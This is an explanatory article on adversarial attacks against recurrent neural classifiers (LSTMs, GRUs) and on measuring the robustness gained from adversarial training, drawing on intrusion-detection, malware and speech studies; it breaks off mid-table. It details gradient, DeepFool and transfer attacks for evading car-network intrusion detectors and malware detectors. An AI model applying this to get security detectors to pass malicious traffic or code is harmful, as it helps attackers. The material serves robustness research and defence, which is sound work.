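# Adversarial training for recurrent classifiers and how to measure the gain in robustness

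## Recurrent classifiers and what adversarial training does to them

A recurrent classifier is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and assigns it to a class. The steps can be packets in a network connection, requests that a program sends to the operating system, sensor readings or words. At each step, the network combines the new input with its hidden state, a vector that summarizes the earlier steps. Like other neural networks, it makes errors on inputs that someone has altered, often only slightly, to fool it. Adversarial training aims to reduce these errors by training the network on such altered inputs with their true labels. Published estimates of the share of these errors it prevents range from almost all to almost none, partly because researchers measured it in different ways.

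Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most language processing, but recurrent networks are still used in several fields where data arrive as a stream. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked recurrent detectors that monitor a car's internal network. In malware detection, the sequence is usually a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes recurrent and convolutional models as extensively explored in this field. Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, still include a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the best-known recurrent design, alongside a convolutional network and a transformer. In a third field, sensor signals, *From Compression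 to Deployment* (2026) runs a small recurrent network on microcontrollers to recognise human movement from three accelerometer channels sampled 50 times a second. However, *Rethinking Temporal Models for TinyML* (2026) compared an LSTM with a convolutional network on five sets of motion and heart signals and judged the convolutional network lighter and more practical for such devices.

### How the network computes and learns

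Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, write the plain recurrent network as two equations:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b_i), \qquad y_t = V h_t + b_y$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $y_t$ holds one score per class. Tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrices $W$, $U$ and $V$ and the biases $b_i$ and $b_y$ are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They are the same at every step, so one network can process sequences of different lengths.

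The designer of a recurrent classifier chooses at which steps it makes a prediction. The recurrent classifiers in *BenchHAR* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition, and in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) predict from the hidden state at the last step. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) instead had their LSTM classify at every packet, so that it could raise an alarm before the connection ended. An attacker can tamper with every step if the classifier predicts only at the end, but cannot undo an alarm at packet 5 by changing packet 20.

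Some studies use an LSTM without giving it much of a sequence. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reduced each connection to 30 features, mostly summary statistics such as duration and packet counts. This removed the packet order before the LSTM received the data, so we can learn little about recurrence itself from their results.

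Training needs a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, and the gradient of that loss, which shows how $L$ responds to a small change in each weight. Backpropagation through time obtains the gradient in two passes. It first unfolds the loop into a chain of identical layers, one per step, and runs the sequence forward. Then it works backward from the last step. If $\delta_t$ stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_t$, then

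$$\delta_t = V^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t} + \left(\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\top} \delta_{t+1}$$

The first term is the effect of the state on the output at its own step, and the second is its effect through all later steps. In a classifier that produces an output only at the last step, the first term is zero at every earlier step, so an early input affects the output only through the second term. Since every step uses the same $W$, the gradient for $W$ is the sum of the contributions from all steps.

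One more application of the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input itself:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = U^\top \,\mathrm{diag}(1-h_t^2)\, \delta_t$$

where the square applies to each component of $h_t$. Ordinary training has little use for this quantity. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, remark that one needs it only when there is a layer below to train. An attacker needs exactly this, because it shows in which direction to push each input to raise the loss.

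The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor $\partial h_{t+1}/\partial h_t$ for every time step. Over 100 steps, factors that each shrink the gradient to 0.9 of its size leave about 0.00003 of it, while factors that each enlarge it to 1.1 times its size make it grow nearly 14,000-fold. Ghojogh and Ghodsi note that vanishing gradients are more common than exploding ones in recurrent networks.

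Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) designed the LSTM to prevent this. It adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and gates that control what enters and leaves it. Without the optional "peephole" links from cell to gates, the version that Greff and colleagues treat as standard reads as follows, with their block output written as $h_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{candidate input}\\
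i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
c_t &= z_t \odot i_t + c_{t-1} \odot f_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. Each gate therefore scales each component of a vector by a factor between 0 and 1. The important line is the fifth, where the old cell state passes to the next step through one multiplication by $f_t$. With a forget gate at 0.99, over a third of the gradient along that path survives 100 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported learning across gaps of more than 1,000 steps, while the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a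 figure of several hundred. The forget gate was added later, and Greff and colleagues found in 5,400 training runs that it was one of the two most critical parts of the design. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant that merges the input and forget gates into one.

### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ a sequence with true class $y$, and $A(x)$ the allowed changes, meaning the set of altered sequences that an attacker could produce from $x$. An adversarial example is a sequence $x'$ such that

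$$x' \in A(x), \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad \text{and the true class of } x' \text{ is still } y.$$

Often $A(x)$ contains everything within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is then the attacker's budget. An altered input counts as an adversarial example only if its true label stays the same. If someone alters a malicious program until it is harmless, a detector that passes it has classified it correctly.

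Definitions of an adversarial example differ slightly between papers, which affects what counts as a successful attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to the input that changes the classifier's original answer $f(x)$. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, look for the smallest change that makes the answer differ from the true label $y$. The two definitions agree when the original answer is correct. When it is wrong, the second requires no change, while the first could count a correction as a successful attack.

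Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the target's outputs or a substitute model trained to imitate it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the defended model and runs it against that model. A gradient-based attack is not adaptive if the attacker computes altered inputs on the baseline model and then replays them against the defended one.

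How much the attacker knows about the detector matters in practice. On the harder of their two vehicle datasets, Longari and colleagues degraded detection by up to 60% with white-box attacks and by up to 43% with black-box attacks. Some of the messages altered with less knowledge were easier to detect than the originals.

High accuracy on unaltered data offers little protection against adversarial samples. Hartl and colleagues' LSTM classified more than 98% of connections correctly on both of their datasets, but they could disguise about 80% of the malicious samples as harmless by changing only packet lengths and the gaps between packets.

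### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which researchers now usually state it. With the set $A(x)$ in place of their additive changes, so that it also covers inserting or swapping words, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

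Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights, $D$ the distribution of sequences and their true labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over $D$. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss for these weights and this sequence. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep that highest loss low on average. If the true inner maximum were close to zero for every input, no allowed change would fool the network.

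Nobody can compute that maximum for a network of realistic size. The movie reviews in the study by Papernot and colleagues are about 71 words long, with a dictionary of 10,000 words, so an attacker who may replace any nine words in a review has more than $10^{46}$ versions to choose from. With numerical inputs, the attacker can use gradient ascent, but the loss is not concave in the input and has many local maxima, so the ascent may end at one that is not the highest.

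In practice, developers use an attack to approximate the maximum loss. For each batch of training data, they run the attack on the current network, replace the original sequences with the altered ones (or add the altered ones to the batch), and update the weights as usual. The attack can't find a loss above the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on that maximum. The bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because it has become harder for this one attack to search, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

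To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted a many-step gradient attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss peaks it reached all had similar heights. This is decent evidence that gradient attacks seldom fall far short of the maximum loss on such networks, though they concede that isolated higher peaks may exist. They tested only convolutional image classifiers, and the loss surface of an LSTM over 500 packets may not be as well behaved.

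The outer step has a similar justification. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at a true inner maximum gives a direction for updating the weights that lowers the worst-case loss. The image networks met neither condition, but training still worked. An LSTM with tanh and sigmoid functions is smooth, so the only unmet condition is the true maximum. Adversarial training can also require a larger network, since small image networks trained against a strong attack sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same class.

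### What changes when the input is a sequence

An image classifier usually takes a fixed grid of pixels, whose values can each be raised or lowered slightly. Hartl and colleagues list several ways in which sequences differ. Their lengths vary, so a step that decides the class of one connection may not exist in another, and a limit of ten altered packets may cover a small part of one flow but all of another. Sequences also have no natural distance measure. Rearranging a sentence can change the word at almost every position without changing the meaning. Relying on order can also be a weakness. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) warns that reordering a program's calls may evade a sequence model, and studies the alternative of counting calls and ignoring their order.

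Because the same weights $U$ and $W$ process every step, a change that pushes the hidden state in a harmful direction at one step may do so again at the next, and small changes can accumulate. The LSTM's long memory helps the attacker, because a changed early input can still influence the classification many steps later. Hartl and colleagues found that the first packets of a connection were already crucial to their classifier. But the gradient reaches these early steps last, after the most multiplications, so a gradient attack on a long sequence can overlook an early change that would have worked, and its failure can then be mistaken for robustness.

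Words and program calls raise a different obstacle, since nothing lies halfway between two of them. A network represents each word as a vector, and following the gradient may lead to a vector that matches no word. Papernot and colleagues got around this by choosing the dictionary word whose vector differed from the original word's in roughly the direction of the gradient. Changing about nine words per review made their LSTM misclassify all 2,000 reviews. However, the reviews came from its own training set, and few human readers would miss the alteration in one that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

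### Resisting one attack and falling to another

Some reported gains are large. Longari and colleagues cite an experiment on an LSTM that monitored in-vehicle Ethernet. Gradient attacks cut its recall, the share of malicious traffic it caught, to 2%, and retraining on adversarial examples brought recall back to about 98%. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) reports that a hardened LSTM for vehicle networks had 99.47% accuracy on clean data and between 98.95% and 99.475% under four attacks.

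In those last figures, robust and clean accuracy agree almost to the second decimal, so the attacks had practically no effect. The network may be nearly immune, or the attacks may be too much like the ones it trained on, since all four are similar gradient methods. The results are consistent with both explanations.

In work on images, networks have appeared much more robust under a weak attack than under a stronger one. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a single-step gradient attack with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples it produced and showed no robustness to a many-step attack. With a small budget, the two attacks find nearly the same examples, so the single-step attack is a reasonable choice for training. Even for their successfully hardened CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy depended on the attack. The network classified 87.3%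 of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. A developer who tested only with the single-step attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and a still stronger attack might lower the accuracy further.

Raj and colleagues also report that many intrusion detection defences collapse under stronger, adaptive attacks. The robustness gain is the difference between the hardened model's robustness score and the baseline's, and it means little unless both were measured under equally strong attacks.

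## Setting the allowed changes and building the attacks

A robust accuracy of 90% can describe a strong classifier or an attacker with very little freedom. The developer therefore has to write down the allowed changes $A(x)$ before running any attack, and to use the same set for the baseline and the hardened model. When each step $t$ of the sequence holds several numerical features $x_{t,j}$, most cases fit the form

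$$A(x)=\Big\{x'\in V:\;\; m_{t,j}\,l_{t,j}\le x'_{t,j}-x_{t,j}\le m_{t,j}\,u_{t,j}\ \text{ for all } t,j,\quad c(x,x')\le B\Big\}$$

The mask $m_{t,j}$ is 1 where the attacker controls the feature and 0 elsewhere. The limits $l_{t,j}\le 0\le u_{t,j}$ set how far the feature may fall or rise. $V$ contains the sequences that are valid and still do what the attacker needs, and $c$ measures how much of the budget $B$ a change uses.

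### What the attacker controls and what must keep working

Most of the car detectors that Longari and colleagues attacked read a window of 40 packets, in which the attacker's packets are mixed with the car's own messages. The attacker cannot rewrite the car's messages, so the researchers multiplied every change by a mask that allowed changes only to the injected packets. The limits $l$ and $u$ restrict the direction of each change. An attacker who can delay a packet but cannot send it early can only lengthen the gap before it, so $l=0$ for that feature.

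Whether a changed input is valid often depends on its number format. Longari and colleagues divided each signal by the largest number its bits can hold, kept the result between 0 and 1, and rounded it to a value the bits can represent. A 9-bit signal has 512 possible values, about 0.002 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.001. A one-bit flag changes only if the attack pushes it by at least 0.5. An attack that takes many tiny steps and rounds after each one may therefore never leave its starting point. It is safer to accumulate the steps in an unrounded copy and round only when checking whether the attack has worked.

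The altered sequence must also keep its true class, and attacks on sensor values easily break this condition. Longari and colleagues plotted the packets that had escaped detection and found that several sequences were very close to what the legitimate control unit would have sent, so the car would have behaved almost as if nobody had attacked it. To exclude such cases, the developer can require the injected signal to stay near the attacker's intended value.

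For speech, people can check the true class by listening. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2017) attacked networks that recognise a speaker's gender, emotion or identity. Ten listeners heard five altered recordings. They identified the emotion every time and the gender 98% of the time, and judged every recording to be natural speech.

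Few people can judge an electrocardiogram or an accelerometer trace in this way. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, propose a "Camouflage Coefficient" for time series. If $i$ is the original class and $k$ the class that the classifier wrongly assigns, it is

$$C(x')=\frac{\|x'-\mu_i\|/d_i}{\|x'-\mu_k\|/d_k}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average sequence of class $i$ and $d_i$ the average distance of that class's members from it. Above 1, the altered series is relatively closer to the wrong class than to its own, and the error is no longer surprising. The coefficient is cheap to compute, but it compares series point by point, so a heartbeat that starts a few steps later can look distant from its own class.

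An attacker on a live network has to alter a packet before the later ones exist, whereas a lab gradient attack usually starts from the finished sequence. Longari and colleagues tested whether an attacker could compute a sequence in advance and inject it when similar traffic came up again. For two of the twelve message types, whose signals vary slowly, 95% of such injections escaped detection when, on average, the 38 preceding packets matched. The other ten types offered few suitable moments for injection. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that could in principle alter a signal such as a speech command in real time. A test that gives the attacker the whole sequence in advance overstates the practical danger, but that is the safer error when trying to show that a model is robust.

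### Counting the cost, and sequences of different length

For numerical features, let $\delta = x'-x$. The usual costs are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_{t,j}|\delta_{t,j}|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{t,j}\delta_{t,j}^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_{t,j}|\delta_{t,j}|$$

The L1 distance adds up the sizes of all changes, the L2 distance gives large changes more weight, and the L-infinity distance counts only the largest change. These distances make sense only on normalised features, because a feature measured in bytes would otherwise outweigh one measured in seconds. The meaning of the budget also depends on how the developer normalised the features. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a feature's range after scaling to run from 0 to 1, but a tenth of a standard deviation after standardisation.

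For words and program calls, the size of a change is usually the number of tokens that the attacker adds or replaces. Papernot and colleagues suggest using the number of altered steps as the distance for any type of sequence. Wang and colleagues consider that count insufficient for time series, where a single altered point may be obvious. When they moved one point of a heart trace by 38% of the range, the spike was easy to see, but a change of the same size to one pixel of a photograph was hard to notice.

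Sequence length affects each of these measures of change differently. With $T$ steps of $D$ features and a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each value, the total L1 change can reach $\varepsilon TD$ and the L2 change $\varepsilon\sqrt{TD}$, so the attacker can make a larger total change to a longer sequence. Gong and Poellabauer calculate that if a neuron has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attacker can shift its activation by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to $n$ even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the total change is limited instead, an attacker who spreads it evenly can move each value less as the sequence grows. Under a fixed L2 limit, for example, each value can move only half as far when the sequence is four times as long.

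Allowing a fixed number of token changes is even less suitable. Papernot and colleagues changed about nine words per review, which is about 13% of an average review but nearly all of a ten-word one. They needed to change only one word to flip the classification of a review of that length.

The budget should reflect what limits the attacker. If every injected packet adds to the risk of discovery, a fixed number of packets is reasonable for connections of any length. In most other cases, a limit on the change to each value combined with a maximum share of altered steps treats short and long sequences more evenly, provided that the developer states how to round that share for very short ones. The mask should also exclude padding. Gong and Poellabauer padded or cut recordings that averaged 4.46 seconds to a fixed six seconds, so about a quarter of the input for a recording of average length was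 added silence.

Longari and colleagues take the largest change to any feature in each malicious packet and report the average over packets. This makes attacks of different lengths comparable, but it hides how the changes are distributed. An average of 0.17 could come from a moderate change to every packet or a complete rewrite of one packet in six.

### The fast gradient sign method on a three-step network

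A network with one input and one hidden value per step is small enough to follow by hand:

$$h_t=\tanh(x_t-0.5\,h_{t-1}),\qquad h_0=0,\qquad z=2h_3-0.2$$

Suppose a positive output $z$ means "malicious", and the sequence $x=(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ is malicious. The hidden values are 0.462, −0.031 and 0.115, and the output is +0.030, so the classifier is correct by a small margin.

The backward pass starts at the last step, where $\partial z/\partial x_3=2(1-h_3^2)=1.97$. Each step further back multiplies the gradient by the recurrent weight −0.5 and by the slope of that step's tanh. The gradient is therefore −0.99 for $x_2$ and 0.39 for $x_1$.

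The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The loss rises as $z$ falls, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the attacker lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raises $x_2$. The network's output for the altered sequence $(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.0)$ is −0.31, so it now classifies the sequence as harmless. To aim for a particular wrong class, the attacker can use the version that Xu and colleagues give, which instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of that class's loss.

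Now suppose that the values may only rise. The attacker would like to lower $x_1$ and $x_3$ but cannot, so only $x_2$ moves. The output falls to −0.07, which is still an error, but the restriction has removed about 70% of the attack's effect. The choice of distance matters almost as much:

| Restriction | Altered sequence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity distance at most 0.1 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.00) | −0.31 |
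| L2 distance at most 0.1 | (0.48, 0.24, 0.01) | −0.20 |
| L1 distance at most 0.1 | (0.50, 0.20, 0.00) | −0.17 |
| L-infinity distance at most 0.1, values may only rise | (0.50, 0.30, 0.10) | −0.07 |

The network and the number 0.1 are the same in every row. If the constant in $z$ were +0.05 instead of −0.2, every output would be 0.25 higher, and the first attack would still succeed but the last three would fail. Two studies that report robustness "at 0.1" may therefore have tested very different things.

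The method needs one forward and one backward pass per sequence. Papernot and colleagues point out that it works on recurrent networks without modification, as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. It is useful for training with limited compute and for checking new code, but it is too weak to be the only test of robustness.

### Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner objective

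In the three-step network, the output always rises with $x_1$ and $x_3$ and falls with $x_2$, so the sign step lands exactly on the worst allowed change. In a realistic network, the direction of the gradient changes along the way, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{A(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

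Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{A(x)}$ moves the result to the nearest allowed sequence. If the limit applies to each value separately, clipping is enough. The attacker often runs the search from several random starting points in $A(x)$.

Each iteration of the attack takes one forward and one backward pass. Training against seven iterations takes about eight times as long as ordinary training, since each weight update needs one more forward and backward pass. This attack is the usual choice for training when the developer has enough compute. For testing, it should run with more iterations and several restarts.

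The L2 version of the method by Longari and colleagues divides the gradient by its length before applying the mask, so part of every step goes to packets that the attacker cannot alter. If only $x_2$ were free in the three-step network, an L2 step of 0.1 computed in this order would move it by only 0.044. Later iterations can make up for the loss, but applying the mask first avoids it.

They also tried a version in which each step is smaller than the one before by a constant factor $\omega$. If the first step is $\varepsilon_0$, no value can change by more than $\varepsilon_0/(1-\omega)$ in total, however long the attack runs. This limit may be why the attack changed packets by only 0.02 on average and lowered recall by only 8 percentage points when the attacker knew the detector, compared with 20 points for the L2 version.

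The most successful method in that study was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear at each iteration and jumps to where the score would cross the threshold. It lowered recall by 31 points on average, but it also made the largest changes, 0.17 compared with 0.08 for the L2 version. The attacks had no fixed total budget and ran until the packet escaped detection or the attack failed, usually after 50 iterations, so the averages cannot show which method is stronger. When a small LSTM had to detect an attack that gradually changes one signal, the L2 version lowered recall by 46 points with an average change of 0.13, while DeepFool lowered it by 39 points with an average change of 0.25.

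Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest successful change instead of the highest loss within a budget. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\Big\{s_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}s_j(x'),\;0\Big\}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of class $j$, and $\alpha$ now weighs success against distance. The second term disappears once some wrong class has the highest score, and from then on the attack only reduces the distance. In the three-step network, that term is $\alpha\max\{z,0\}$. With $\alpha=0.005$, the search stops at an output of about +0.017 and fails. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.012 takes it to the boundary, at a distance of 0.013 from the original.

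The attacker does not know the right $\alpha$ and has to try several. Ten values with 100 iterations each take 1,000 gradient computations per sequence, which is far too slow for training. The attack is useful in testing, to estimate how far each input is from being misclassified and to check projected gradient descent. Because it uses scores instead of probabilities, it also avoids the very small gradients that occur when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

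### Why fading gradients can weaken an attack

Backpropagation through time unfolds a recurrent network's loop in every ordinary training run. One gradient takes time and memory proportional to the sequence's length, so anyone who could train the network on long sequences can also compute the gradient for an attack. This counts against Wang and colleagues' argument that the loops prevent direct differentiation and that unfolding them is too slow for long series. The more serious difficulty is that the gradient may be almost zero for most of the input.

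Gong and Poellabauer encountered this in a speech classifier that splits six seconds of sound (96,000 samples) into 40-millisecond frames and passes them to an LSTM. The gradient of the loss was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples. They attribute this to the product of factors $\partial h_{t+1}/\partial h_t$, which they expect to vanish because the slope of tanh is never above 1, and they call the problem inherent to recurrent networks. However, their derivation leaves out the recurrent matrix $W$, which can make the gradient grow instead if its weights are large enough.

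The three-step network does have small weights. An input $k$ steps before the end has a gradient of at most $2\times0.5^k$, which is about 0.002 at ten steps and 0.000002 at twenty. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient rounds to exactly zero at about 150 steps.

When the gradient shrinks toward the early inputs, an L2 step makes nearly all of its change to the last few inputs, because the step is proportional to the gradient. A sign step ignores the gradient's size and moves even the early inputs by the full limit, but this helps the attack only if the computed sign is correct. Rounding errors may determine the sign when the gradient is very small, and inputs whose gradient has become zero don't move at all.

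Small gradients for the early inputs don't weaken the attack if those inputs have little influence on the output. In the three-step network and any longer version of it, the sizes of all the gradients add up to less than 4, so changes of at most 0.1 per value cannot move the output by more than 0.4, even over a million steps. This also limits the growth with length that Gong and Poellabauer derived, because their derivation relies on the neuron giving early and late inputs similar weight.

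A gradient attack becomes misleading when the gradient is small only near the current value. Suppose that the first input is 3 instead of 0.5. Tanh is almost flat there, and the gradient for $x_1$ is 0.004, so based on the gradient, lowering $x_1$ to 0 should reduce the output by about 0.013. The output actually falls from +0.28 to −0.20, a change nearly 40 times as large, and the classification flips. An almost shut gate in an LSTM is similar, because only a larger change opens it. If the budget allows such a change, a gradient attack may miss it.

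Averaging the LSTM's states over all words before assigning a class, as Papernot and colleagues' review classifier does, can reduce the problem because it gives every word a direct path to the output. Random starting points also help, because some lie where tanh and the gates are not flat.

### Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian method for tokens

The methods so far assume that the attacker can move an input by any small amount. For words, Papernot and colleagues use the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input:

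$$J[i,j]=\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

They obtain it by unfolding the network and applying the chain rule. In their review classifier, $x_i$ is a vector of 128 numbers that represents word $i$, so each entry of the Jacobian is also a vector of 128 numbers. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Classify the review, and compute the Jacobian for the class $y$ that the network assigned.
2. Choose a word $i$.
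3. Find the dictionary word whose vector lies in the direction that most nearly lowers the score of $y$. In symbols, this is the word $w$ that minimises $\|\mathrm{sgn}(x_i-w)-\mathrm{sgn}(J[i,y])\|$.
4. Replace word $i$ with $w$, and stop if the classification has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With only two classes, lowering the score of one is enough, because the probability of the other must rise. If a network produces an output at every step, the attacker can also target a single step by altering inputs with a large Jacobian entry for that step and small entries for the others.

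Most of the computation goes into searching the dictionary rather than calculating the gradients. Each replacement requires comparing 10,000 words in 128 coordinates, or 1.28 million comparisons, and an average review requires about 12 million. This is fast enough for testing and, with a smaller dictionary, for training.

However, the method is a fairly weak attack. It compares only signs, ignoring how far apart two words are, and does not specify which word to replace first. It also uses the gradient at the original word to predict the effect of replacing it with a quite different one. Its 100% success rate was measured on training reviews, and the network classified only 78% of new reviews correctly even without an attack. Later word-substitution searches test candidate words on the network itself and consider only words of similar meaning.

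### Attacks without the target's gradients

The simplest attack draws random changes from $A(x)$ and keeps any that cause an error. Each try takes one forward pass. In the three-step network, about 42% of random changes of up to 0.1 per value flip the class, but only because the original output is so close to zero. On long inputs, random changes mostly cancel out. If a neuron has $n$ weights of size about $m$, a change with random signs shifts its activation by roughly $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, compared with $\varepsilon m n$ for the best choice of signs. With 96,000 inputs, the shift from random signs is about 300 times smaller.

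Random changes are a useful control. If they cause as many errors as a gradient attack within the same budget, the gradient attack is probably not working. Comparing an adversarially trained model with one trained on random changes also shows how much of the gain in robustness comes from noise alone.

Other attacks query the target repeatedly and follow its decision boundary. Wang and colleagues note that two of the best-known work on time series but are extremely slow. A substitute-model attack needs fewer queries, or none. The attacker only has to train another network on similar data, run a white-box attack on it, and send the altered sequences to the target. Wang and colleagues describe the results of this method as unstable.

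A substitute model can also get around vanishing gradients. Gong and Poellabauer replaced the LSTM in their speech classifier with convolutional layers, which gave usable gradients for all 96,000 samples and nearly the same accuracy. They ran two iterations of the gradient sign method on this network and tested the LSTM on the resulting audio. With changes limited to 0.015 on a signal scaled from 0 to 1, the LSTM's error rate on emotion recognition rose from 16% to 48%, which is close to guessing, while the convolutional network's rose from 15% to 42.5%. The LSTM's error rate also rose more than the convolutional network's in the other two tasks, from 12% to 31% for gender and from 31% to 62% for speaker recognition.

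The two networks have the same design up to the last layers, which probably helped the examples transfer. The study shows that attacking the LSTM through the other network works, but not how much the attacker gains from it, because it gives no error rates for a direct attack on the LSTM or for random noise of the same strength.

### How well attacks transfer between LSTMs and GRUs

Longari and colleagues give the most detailed figures on transfer between recurrent networks. They trained a short LSTM with two layers, a long one with four, and two GRUs of corresponding sizes. Each network predicts the next packet from the previous 39 and raises an alarm if the real packet differs too much from the prediction, so it is not a classifier in the strict sense.

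The researchers inserted several kinds of attack into recordings of a car on the road and built adversarial examples on each network in turn. For examples built on the short LSTM, recall fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Inserted attack and method | Training data of source and target | Short LSTM | Long LSTM | Short GRU | Long GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values, DeepFool | same | 59.9 (source itself) | 30.9 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
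| Random values, DeepFool | separate | 21.2 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Gradual change of one signal, L2 | same | 46.3 (source itself) | 30.9 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradual change of one signal, L2 | separate | 13.2 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Old packets added, L2 | same | 45.1 (source itself) | 30.3 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| Old packets added, L2 | separate | 19.8 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 20.3 |
| Old packets in place of new ones, L2 | same | 18.6 (source itself) | 12.4 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
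| Old packets in place of new ones, L2 | separate | 5.8 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The adversarial examples usually kept between a third and three quarters of their effect on another network when source and target were trained on the same data, and usually less than half when they were trained on separate data. In most rows, whether the target was an LSTM or a GRU made little difference. When the training data differed, a target with exactly the same design as the source was no easier to fool than one with a different design.

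The figures for a further inserted attack, which drives one signal to its minimum, are an exception and harder to trust. DeepFool examples built on a long LSTM lowered the recall of a second long LSTM, trained on separate data, by 42 points, but that of the short LSTM by only 18. In the same results, packet changes that average 0.00 coincide with a 16-point rise in the short GRU's recall. Such small changes can hardly have caused the rise, so the recall before and after may come from different samples.

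Transfer was also inconsistent on a second, simpler dataset, where only DeepFool had any effect. For false gear signals, examples built on the short LSTM lowered its own recall by 40 points and the short GRU's by 44, but barely affected networks trained on separate data. For false engine speeds, by contrast, networks trained on separate data lost 44 points each, while the other networks trained on the same data lost at most 3. An attacker who relies on a substitute therefore cannot easily predict whether an attack will transfer, and a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is robust.

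Replaying the baseline model's adversarial examples against a hardened model is also a transfer attack, and these numbers show how much it can inflate the robustness gain. In the rows for a gradual change, the long LSTM lost 15 points less than the short LSTM, for which the researchers had built the examples, and the short GRU lost 22 points less. All of these networks detected about 62% of the unaltered attack packets, and none had been adversarially trained. A developer who presented the short GRU as the hardened version of the short LSTM could have claimed a 22-point gain that came entirely from using examples built for another network.

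## Running adversarial training on numerical sequences

Adversarial examples built for one network often lose much of their effect on another, and during adversarial training every weight update makes the network a slightly different one. The developer therefore has to decide how often to rebuild the examples. The loop itself is short:

1. Train the baseline model in the ordinary way, and keep a copy for the later comparison.
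2. Run an attack of $K$ gradient steps on the current network, within the allowed changes $A(x)$, and store each altered sequence with its true label.
3. Train on batches that mix stored and unaltered sequences.
4. After a chosen interval, return to step 2 and rebuild the stored sequences.
5. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), measure clean and robust accuracy on separate validation data, using a stronger attack than in step 2. Keep the weights that do best.

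A developer who never returns to step 2 trains on a fixed set of examples. Otherwise, the interval can be several epochs or a single batch. The choice has a large effect on the cost, which is easiest to count in forward and backward passes per sequence. With ten attack steps, 50 epochs of training, and altered sequences that replace the originals, the count is as follows:

| When the developer runs the attack | Passes per sequence | Relative to ordinary training |
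|---|---|---|
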